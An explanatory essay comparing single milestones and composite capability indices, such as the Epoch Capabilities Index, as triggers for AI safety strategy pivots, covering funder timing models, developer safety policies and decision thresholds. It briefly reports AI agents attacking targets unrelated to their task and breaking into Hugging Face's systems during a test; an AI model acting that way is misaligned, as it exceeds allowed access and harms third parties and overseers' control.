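# Composite Indicators or Single Milestones as Triggers for Changing AI Safety Strategy

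## What it means to tie a change of strategy to evidence

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, have to plan without knowing how fast the technology will advance. Some of their work, such as training new researchers, yields benefits over many years, while other work, such as monitoring the models that companies run today, matters most if very capable systems arrive soon. An organisation can decide beforehand that certain evidence of AI progress will make it move money or staff from one to the other, or delay planned work. A large change of this kind is a strategy pivot, and the rule for which evidence prompts it is a trigger. The evidence may be one conspicuous event or measurement, or a number computed from many.

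A funder with money in reserve faces a simple version of this problem. It can pay now for safeguards that would help within two years, or it can invest the money and wait. If it spends early and powerful AI turns out to be decades away, the safeguards will be out of date before anyone needs them. If it waits too long, it will be too late to fund things that take time to build, such as a trained team.

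Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made such a pivot by judging many signals together, without setting a threshold in advance. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The head of the programme attributes the urgency to experts moving their forecasts closer, AI becoming good at writing software on its own, unprecedented revenue growth at the leading companies, and the persuasive experience of using the models every day. The funder also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organisations ready to absorb their money.

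*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to estimate how much a trigger could be worth. In the model, a single funder buys safety research and influence over developers, and chooses its yearly spending to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) turns out well. The model can include a "fire alarm", a moment at which the funder learns when AGI will arrive and can spend its reserves at the last minute. Compared with having no alarm, spending a tenth of the money over a six-month warning raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and spending a fifth over a year's warning raised it by 56%. The alarm also made it optimal to spend more in the years before the warning. The inputs were the two researchers' own guesses, and the modelled alarm is never wrong, so a real trigger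 would be worth less on the same assumptions.

Models of this sort give different estimates of how much to hold back. Cook and Corlouer put the best spending rate in most scenarios between 5% and 35% of capital a year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5%, even with AGI expected soon, though its author does not believe the model is correct either. The lower the best rate is, the more money stays in reserve and the more depends on the signal for releasing it.

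### Why people fix the rule beforehand

In early 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked out a question for AI developers with help from outside advisers: which abilities would you be unprepared to handle safely if your models showed them? *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the intended answer as a series of conditional red lines. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire capability, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have followed.

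One reason to fix the rule early is that evidence about AI accumulates gradually. Each new model is somewhat better than the last, so no particular month looks like the time to act. Setting a threshold in advance gives a definite point at which to act, but gradual progress also makes the threshold hard to apply. After two and a half years under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial took so much time that stronger models were out before it ended.

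Pivots also take a lot of resources, and an organisation that has to plan one in a hurry will do it badly. Painter mentions a worry he heard that AI startups with fewer than 30 employees might have to stop their research and put all their staff on security to meet the strictest security requirements. A known trigger lets a company hire and build ahead of time, and Painter has seen this happen. Leaders who might have treated security as a side matter come to see that it could one day delay their next model.

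Decision-makers may also be tempted to reinterpret evidence once it becomes inconvenient, since the people who judge whether a threshold has been crossed are often those who would bear the burden of changing strategy. A trigger written in advance lets staff and outsiders compare the later decision with the original rule, which makes a change of mind visible but does not prevent it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying that it could not commit to its most ambitious recommendations unless competitors followed them too.

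### Four kinds of signal

Most triggers depend directly or indirectly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The models that matter most for a trigger are frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. People build four kinds of signal from benchmark scores and other evidence.

| Signal | What it is | A trigger that uses it |
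|---|---|---|
| Single milestone | One observable event, or one measure crossing a stated line | A model completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a week |
| Composite index | One number computed from many measures | The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale, passes a chosen value |
| Forecast aggregate | One probability or date computed from many people's or models' forecasts | The median forecaster in a panel expects AI to replace AI researchers within three years |
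| Dashboard | Several indicators side by side, with no merging into one number | A committee reviews benchmark scores, company revenue and security incidents each quarter, and votes |

Once an index has a cutoff, "the index passes 160" is as much a yes-or-no event as the milestone "a model designs a working pathogen". The two differ in what they measure and in how easily an outsider can tell what has happened and why it matters. A milestone usually concerns one ability that anyone can picture, while an index covers many abilities, and nobody can picture what a point on it means without knowing how its makers calculated it. But a trigger that is easy to state can still be very hard to test, as Anthropic's biology threshold was.

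Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. It measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The measure approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation.

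That count is less certain than it looks. The formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also counts benchmarks as saturated when all the leading models score poorly on them. And when the researchers gave the number of test questions its full weight in the error estimate, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The danger for triggers does not depend on the exact figure. Once a benchmark saturates, its scores stop rising even if the models keep improving, so a trigger that relies on it may never fire.

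### Level and rate

A trigger can be based on how capable AI is or how fast it is improving. A level trigger fires when capability reaches a stated point. A rate trigger fires when progress speeds up by a stated amount, for example when an index gains as much in one year as it used to gain in two.

Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. If that pace continues, a level trigger set at 140 would fire in four years, and a rate trigger set at a doubling of the pace would never fire. If the pace doubles after the first year, the index reaches 140 in two and a half years, but the rate trigger can fire well before that, as soon as a few new models have confirmed the steeper slope.

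The choice between a level trigger and a rate trigger therefore depends on the risk. An AI's ability to help build a weapon is dangerous however quickly it arrived, so it calls for a level trigger. The worry that AI will start to improve itself faster than people can check it calls for a rate trigger. The threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one of each. The drawback of a rate trigger is that someone must choose a baseline period and a recent period, and two strong models released close together can look like an acceleration.

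In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited both the rate of AI progress and a specific incident in calling for slower development. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. In the incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal "speed limits" on AI progress to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

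### False alarms, misses and the point at which to act

A trigger can fail through a false alarm or a miss. In a false alarm, it fires when the condition it stands for is absent; for example, the funder spends all its reserves but powerful AI does not arrive. In a miss, the condition is present but the trigger does not fire, or fires too late for the pivot to help. To guard against firing too late, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near.

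How sure should an organisation be before it pivots? Let C be the cost of a needless pivot and L the cost of a missed one, and let p be the probability that the condition holds, given everything known so far. Pivoting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Staying put turns out to be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. The pivot is the better choice when

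pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If a missed pivot is nine times as bad as a needless one, then C = 1, L = 9 and the threshold is 1/10. At a probability of 10%, pivoting and staying put both have an expected loss of 0.9. At 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for pivoting and 2.7 for staying put.

L has to be the extra loss from a miss compared with a timely pivot. Weather forecasters often define the terms differently. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson advise taking precautions when the probability exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution, incurred whether or not the storm comes, and L is the whole loss without it. In their terms, the extra loss from a miss is L − C, and substituting that for L in the formula above gives C/L again. For AI, L should include only the part of the loss from a catastrophe that the pivot would avert. Someone who enters the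 full loss will get a threshold near zero and pivot on very weak evidence.

The rule also works backwards, from a chosen threshold to the relative harms it implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an organisation that waits until short timelines are more likely than not is treating a needless pivot as at least as harmful as a missed one. Few people in AI safety would openly say this. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if powerful AI is far away, which makes C small and justifies acting on a fairly low probability.

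When a trigger fires, someone still has to work out p, the probability that the condition holds. If the condition is present in 50 of 1,000 situations, a trigger that catches 80% of those cases and fires wrongly in 10% of the rest will fire correctly 40 times and wrongly 95 times. The probability that the condition holds when the trigger fires is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30%. With a threshold of 10%, the organisation should pivot, even though about 70% of alarms are false. This calculation is for a single choice made now, but an organisation can often pivot partly, or wait for another reading if little is lost meanwhile.

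Aviation forecasting shows how far practice can depart from the rule. For *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason obtained Qantas's costs for a flight from Singapore to Melbourne: $1,390 for a false warning of bad landing weather and $10,535 for a missed one. The formula gives a threshold of 11.7%, but Melbourne's forecasters issued warnings at about 2% because they feared the consequences of a miss. Their errors cost an estimated $231 per flight, compared with $128 at the right threshold. For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, the best threshold was 0.8%, so no single yes-or-no warning could have suited both flights. The best threshold also differs between AI organisations. A developer that would lose revenue by delaying a training run has a larger C than a funder that can redirect next year's grants, so if both face the same L, the funder should act at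 a lower probability.

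## The case for a single clear milestone

An organisation that knows its threshold must still estimate the probability to compare with it, and its staff may not agree on an estimate. They may find it easier to agree on an event. Two people can differ by twenty years about when an AI will be able to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon and still agree that strong safeguards must exist by then. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky recommends conditional commitments partly for this reason. People who think the ability is close will expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while those who think it is very distant or will never come will expect it to require little more than regular testing.

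### Why conspicuous lines hold

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why some lines attract agreement. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had no plan and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than half past eleven, but it stood out enough that people expected each other to choose it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

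Enemies at war can settle on a limit in the same way, without negotiating. In the Second World War the main powers in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield, although they had large stocks of it. Schelling pointed out that a ban on all gas is simple, while a rule allowing some would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies have no good way to settle. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The limit on their use holds because people everywhere regard the first use of any nuclear weapon as a different kind of act, even though a very small nuclear bomb might do less damage than a heavy conventional raid.

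Limits that don't mark a clear change erode gradually. Schelling describes a child told to stay out of the water who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, then goes deeper, never doing anything very different from what his parents have just allowed. AI progress also comes in small steps. A developer that had promised to stop at 160 on a capability index could correctly argue at 161 that nothing much had changed since 159. It would have more trouble explaining away a model that had broken into a well-defended computer system without help. Laboratory experiments lend some support to using a clear milestone, since groups that must pool money to avert a shared loss do better when they know exactly where the threshold is.

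Schelling's contrast between "none" and "some" is a useful test of a proposed milestone. The first attack that an AI carries out without human help is a "none" milestone, while a "dramatic" acceleration of research is a "some" milestone, and people will argue about how much acceleration counts as dramatic.

A milestone also leaves less room to reinterpret the evidence afterwards, because critics can dispute only whether it happened. With an index, they can question the choice of benchmarks, their weights and the statistical model that combines them, often with good arguments. A simple rule is also easy to remember, so outsiders notice when a company changes it. OpenAI used to say it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk. It rewrote its policy in April 2025, and a day later Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival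 had already released a similar one. A critique of the new policy, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, calls this exception an escape hatch, although OpenAI would have to acknowledge any such change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Not every conspicuous event deserves a costly response. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five conditions for a good tripwire capability:

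- There is a plausible way in which a model with the ability could harm society at large.
- The possible harm is very great. He looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The safeguards may be hard to build. If they are easy, a developer can simply adopt them straight away.
- The description is exact enough to guide the design of a test.
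- The ability might appear fairly soon.

Karnofsky offered six candidate tripwires, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one mass persuasion and one AI research itself. A model would cross the AI research tripwire if it could do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or if it led by any route to dramatically faster progress than in 2022–2024. Karnofsky calls the list a sketch, and none of the six yet had an in-depth public analysis of the risks to support it. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

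He has in mind a limit evaluation, the hardest test of an ability that anyone could practically run within a year or so. For the basic biological tripwire, researchers would give the model to people with no relevant expertise and see whether they could complete a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A control group would attempt the task without the model. For persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing, and a randomised trial would test whether they succeeded.

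Such tests are slow and expensive, so they are useful largely for guiding the design of cheaper ones. Suppose a model cannot coach an amateur unless it can spot errors in a laboratory protocol. If it fails a short quiz on spotting errors, it would very probably fail the limit evaluation too, so nobody needs to run the longer test. If it passes, testers have to move on to something harder. A model that passes the limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled test leaves out many of the difficulties a real attacker would face. But no practical test remains that could show this, so Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

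Most large developers now have rules of this general kind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared 12 published safety policies and found capability thresholds in 9 and conditions for halting development in 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model at the High level needs strong security controls, and in the two misuse categories it also needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

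Schelling's argument works best when everyone recognises the same line, but so far each developer has drawn its own. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would make possible, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's line without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold for it.

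### Where honest observers could disagree

A model can cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in either of two ways. One is to be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that OpenAI does not define further. The other is to cause a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to do so "sustainably for several months".

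The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined a milestone more exactly in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). A developer has a "superhuman coder" when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, and each agent completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. The group later adopted a simpler milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff.

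| Milestone | Disputable words | Two honest readings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical self-improvement | "Superhuman" | Better than the best scientists at every part of research, or better at most parts while people still choose the questions |
| | "Generational" | A new model series, or a gain as large as that from o1 to o3 on some agreed measure |
| | "Causing" | AI did the research, or AI helped while extra computing power did much of the rest |
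| | "Several months" | Three months, or six |
| Superhuman coder | "Coding tasks" | Writing the code for an experiment that someone else has specified, or also working out what a vague request requires |
| | "On average" | An average over the number of tasks, or over the hours that people would need for them |
| Automated coder | "Replace" | The company could manage without human coders, or it has actually stopped employing them |

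Some of these choices matter a great deal. OpenAI illustrates a fivefold speed-up with a generation that takes four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. But only 14 weeks passed between OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 in September 2024 and its announcement of o3 that December, while 19 weeks passed between the release of the full o1 and the release of o3. Depending on which dates are used, a fivefold speed-up means a new generation in under three weeks or in just under four.

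The length of "several months" matters more. Three months at five times the old pace yields 15 months' worth of progress, and six months yields 30. The critique of OpenAI's red line assumes six months, rounds the result up to about three years, and concludes that the trigger would fire far too late. It also points out that Anthropic chose a doubling of the pace where OpenAI chose five times. Anterola and colleagues take "several" to mean three months, which makes the two companies' thresholds closer than they look. Anthropic's is two years' progress in one year, and OpenAI's would be 15 months' progress in three months, so both amount to one year more progress than the trend.

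The superhuman coder is defined with numbers rather than the adjectives in OpenAI's threshold, but only the developer could check those numbers, because outsiders do not know how a company divides its computing power or how fast its best engineer works. OpenAI has also been the only judge of its own progress on self-improvement. According to the critique, it brought in outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement.

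In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal from the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI added that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. That is heavy use of AI, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the staff AI could replace. In the same month the company released its GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). AGI is the best-known milestone in the field, but people define it so differently that OpenAI's announcement could not settle whether AGI had arrived.

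Loose wording affects the weapons thresholds too. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that help novices create known threats, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI has translated the wording of its Critical level into scores on prediction tasks, such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI admits it is difficult to say what score should count as a warning. It chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein task, clearly below the line of 0.60, but the meaning of that result depends on how well the task represents designing a dangerous pathogen.

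### Acting before the line

Critics also object that a clear milestone comes too late. An AI that outperformed every human scientist would be easy to recognise, but by then there might be little time left to prepare. A measured acceleration also lags behind its cause. Anterola and colleagues note that the latest model's score reflects research that people and older models did before it existed. By the time anyone has the score, the new model can already be helping to build its successor.

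One answer is to set the milestone earlier. The critique of OpenAI's threshold suggests halting when METR's time horizon passes two months, meaning that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. The critique admits that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but Schelling's focal points can be arbitrary too, as noon is. Measurement is a more serious problem. Anterola and colleagues judged in May 2026 that METR's test was close to saturation, with only a few tasks left that frontier models could not complete. Such a test cannot reliably show when a model reaches two months.

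A developer can also keep its threshold fixed and act once it can no longer show that a model is below it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The protections made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run it, and harder to get the model's help with such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could provide this level of help, but it could not rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. Anterola and colleagues list the threshold as crossed on a precautionary basis, and they describe OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 later that year in the same way.

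Anthropic gave up fairly little by acting while it was still uncertain. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked a narrow range of requests, most users would never notice them, and Anthropic could still sell the model. A developer might not do the same if it had to delay its most important project.

OpenAI faced that choice in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The milestone does not account for the whole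 delay. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had more evidence and had concluded that the model had crossed the line. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model two days later and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Because OpenAI had acted while it was still uncertain, stricter controls were in force more than three weeks before it was sure.

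Evidence like a working break-in makes milestones attractive because any competent expert can check it. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a sceptic could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not many. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though a company under more commercial pressure could have used the same wording to justify waiting.

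Adding a safety margin also makes the milestone less clear. Outsiders can verify that a break-in happened, but not when a company became unable to rule one out. When Anthropic ran trials of how much its models help people write biological laboratory protocols, it set the threshold in advance at a doubling of the score. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues warn that the differences may be noise. A trigger set at a doubling would not have fired for Opus 4 or Opus 4.5, while one that fires whenever the company cannot rule out the danger might have fired for either, depending on who was judging.

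This difficulty is greatest for AI research, because no single act like a break-in would show that AI had sped up progress fivefold. To let outsiders test OpenAI's wording, Anterola and colleagues had to drop the idea of a "generational" improvement. In their version, a developer crosses the line when its models' scores on a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rise at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months.

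## The case for a composite capability index

A fivefold acceleration that lasts only three months would be hard to see on any single benchmark. A benchmark can separate models only in the middle of its range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. Frontier models pass through the middle quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Each benchmark also covers a narrow range of skills, so a model can become far better at contest mathematics without becoming any better at managing a long software project.

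Supporters of composite indices conclude that only a combined scale can track progress for long enough to guide strategy. As easy benchmarks saturate, harder ones replace them, and the scores of models tested on both show how the two relate. Epoch AI called its index "saturation-proof" for this reason in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but that is true only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

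### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

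score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

- C is the same for a given model on every benchmark.
- D is the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- α sets how fast scores rise around that point. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy questions with very hard ones, because scores on it climb slowly.

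Suppose a benchmark has a slope (α) of 2 and a model's capability (C) is 0.5 above the benchmark's difficulty (D). Then α × (C − D) is 1, and the expected score is σ(1), or 73%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty would score 50%, so the extra half unit of capability raises the score by 23 percentage points. A rise from 2 to 2.5 units above the difficulty raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Under this formula, a small score gain near the ceiling therefore implies a large gain in capability, although a few faulty questions can hide the difference at that level.

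Real benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. They are equally difficult, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points on the public scale for WeirdML and only about 13 for ARC-AGI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, WeirdML would stay informative for two and a half years and ARC-AGI for less than one.

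Researchers can't observe C, D or α directly, so they estimate all three at once from the scores. They can do this because many models have taken several of the same tests. To see how shared tests link models, suppose every slope is 1. Model A takes only an easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals the easy test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above A, since σ(2) is 0.88. B also scores 50% on a hard test, so the hard test's difficulty equals B's capability. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above B. C is therefore 3 units above A, though A and C have no test in common.

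A composite index can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link them. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-4o mini links Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model, to GPT-5. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral 7B scored 54% and GPT-4o mini scored 91%. On a mock version of a hard US mathematics contest, GPT-4o mini scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%.

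The scores alone do not determine a unique scale for capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The Celsius scale likewise needs a zero point and a size of degree, and the freezing and boiling points of water fix both. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and unit of their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

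For the public index, Epoch AI instead stretches and shifts the scale so that two well-known models have fixed scores: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025. When the index launched, the second anchor was GPT-5 on its "medium" reasoning setting. These values are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Differences between scores are meaningful, though, and Epoch AI explains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

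### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, and the other scores came from outside sources whose testing methods varied. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. In a few seconds, a program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher.

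The paper's scale ranks models in roughly the order that users would expect, with GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. As a harder test, the researchers checked whether these scores could predict something outside the data, the time horizons that METR had measured for some of the models. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of those models and tested it on the rest. The line achieved an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

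The same exercise with single benchmarks gave a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough models in common with METR's list. Six of the 18 beat the composite, but each shared at most 13 models with the list, about half as many as the composite did, and a close fit is easier to get with few points. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97 on about ten models. The comparison favours the composite, though the composite must itself have been tested on only about ten held-out models. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so predicting time horizons well is not evidence that the index tracks skill in biology or persuasion.

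Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot describe a model completely. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions still had an average R² of 0.81. They are probably least reliable at the top of the scale, where triggers matter most. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, and the researchers think the method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

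Google DeepMind paid for the research and two of the five authors work there, so a company whose models the index ranks helped design the method. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights, and the code is public.

### What Epoch AI has changed

Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics. This produces a range of plausible values for each capability, and Epoch AI publishes their average with a 90% credible interval, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks influence the result less. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

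A stricter entry rule also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range carry little information. The number of benchmarks has risen to 41. Epoch AI used to score each setting of a model separately, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. According to AIgazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, each model now has one score, based on its best result across all settings.

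Every new result alters the whole fit, so old scores change. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in one Epoch AI dataset and 153.3 in the September 2026 dataset. Anyone who sets a trigger at 153 has to specify which edition of the index counts.

### The trend and the leading models

On the paper's scale, the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on the public scale, where the 0.84-unit gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points.

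That average combines a slower period with a faster one. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and April 2024 fitted best. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI compared the two lines only with a single straight line, not a smooth curve, so the data may fit a gradual acceleration equally well.

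A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, divides the models by type instead of searching for a date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have advanced by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Other models had advanced by 6 points a year. The ratio between the two rates is a little over 2, so a trigger set to fire when the rate of progress doubles would have fired under this analysis but not under the earlier one.

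Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar break in several measures of capability, but warns that it may be less general than it looks. Developers train reasoning models largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and the benchmarks also tend to concentrate on those subjects.

These were the highest scores on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
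|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals overlap almost entirely. Each is about six points wide, or five months of progress at the recent pace, so nobody could tell to within a few weeks when the frontier passed a given level.

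OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 166 for Astra, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, had projected 165.3 for that date. Astra was almost exactly on trend, so this one release gives no sign of a further acceleration. Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

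By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Someone who wants to know when AI can replace researchers would learn more from a test of that kind than from the ECI.

### A plain average and a narrower index

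A capability index can be calculated without a statistical model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of scores on a set of tests, which numbered nine by November 2026. Anyone with the scores and weights can recalculate the index, and Artificial Analysis also publishes a breakdown by test, so readers who distrust the total can examine the individual results.

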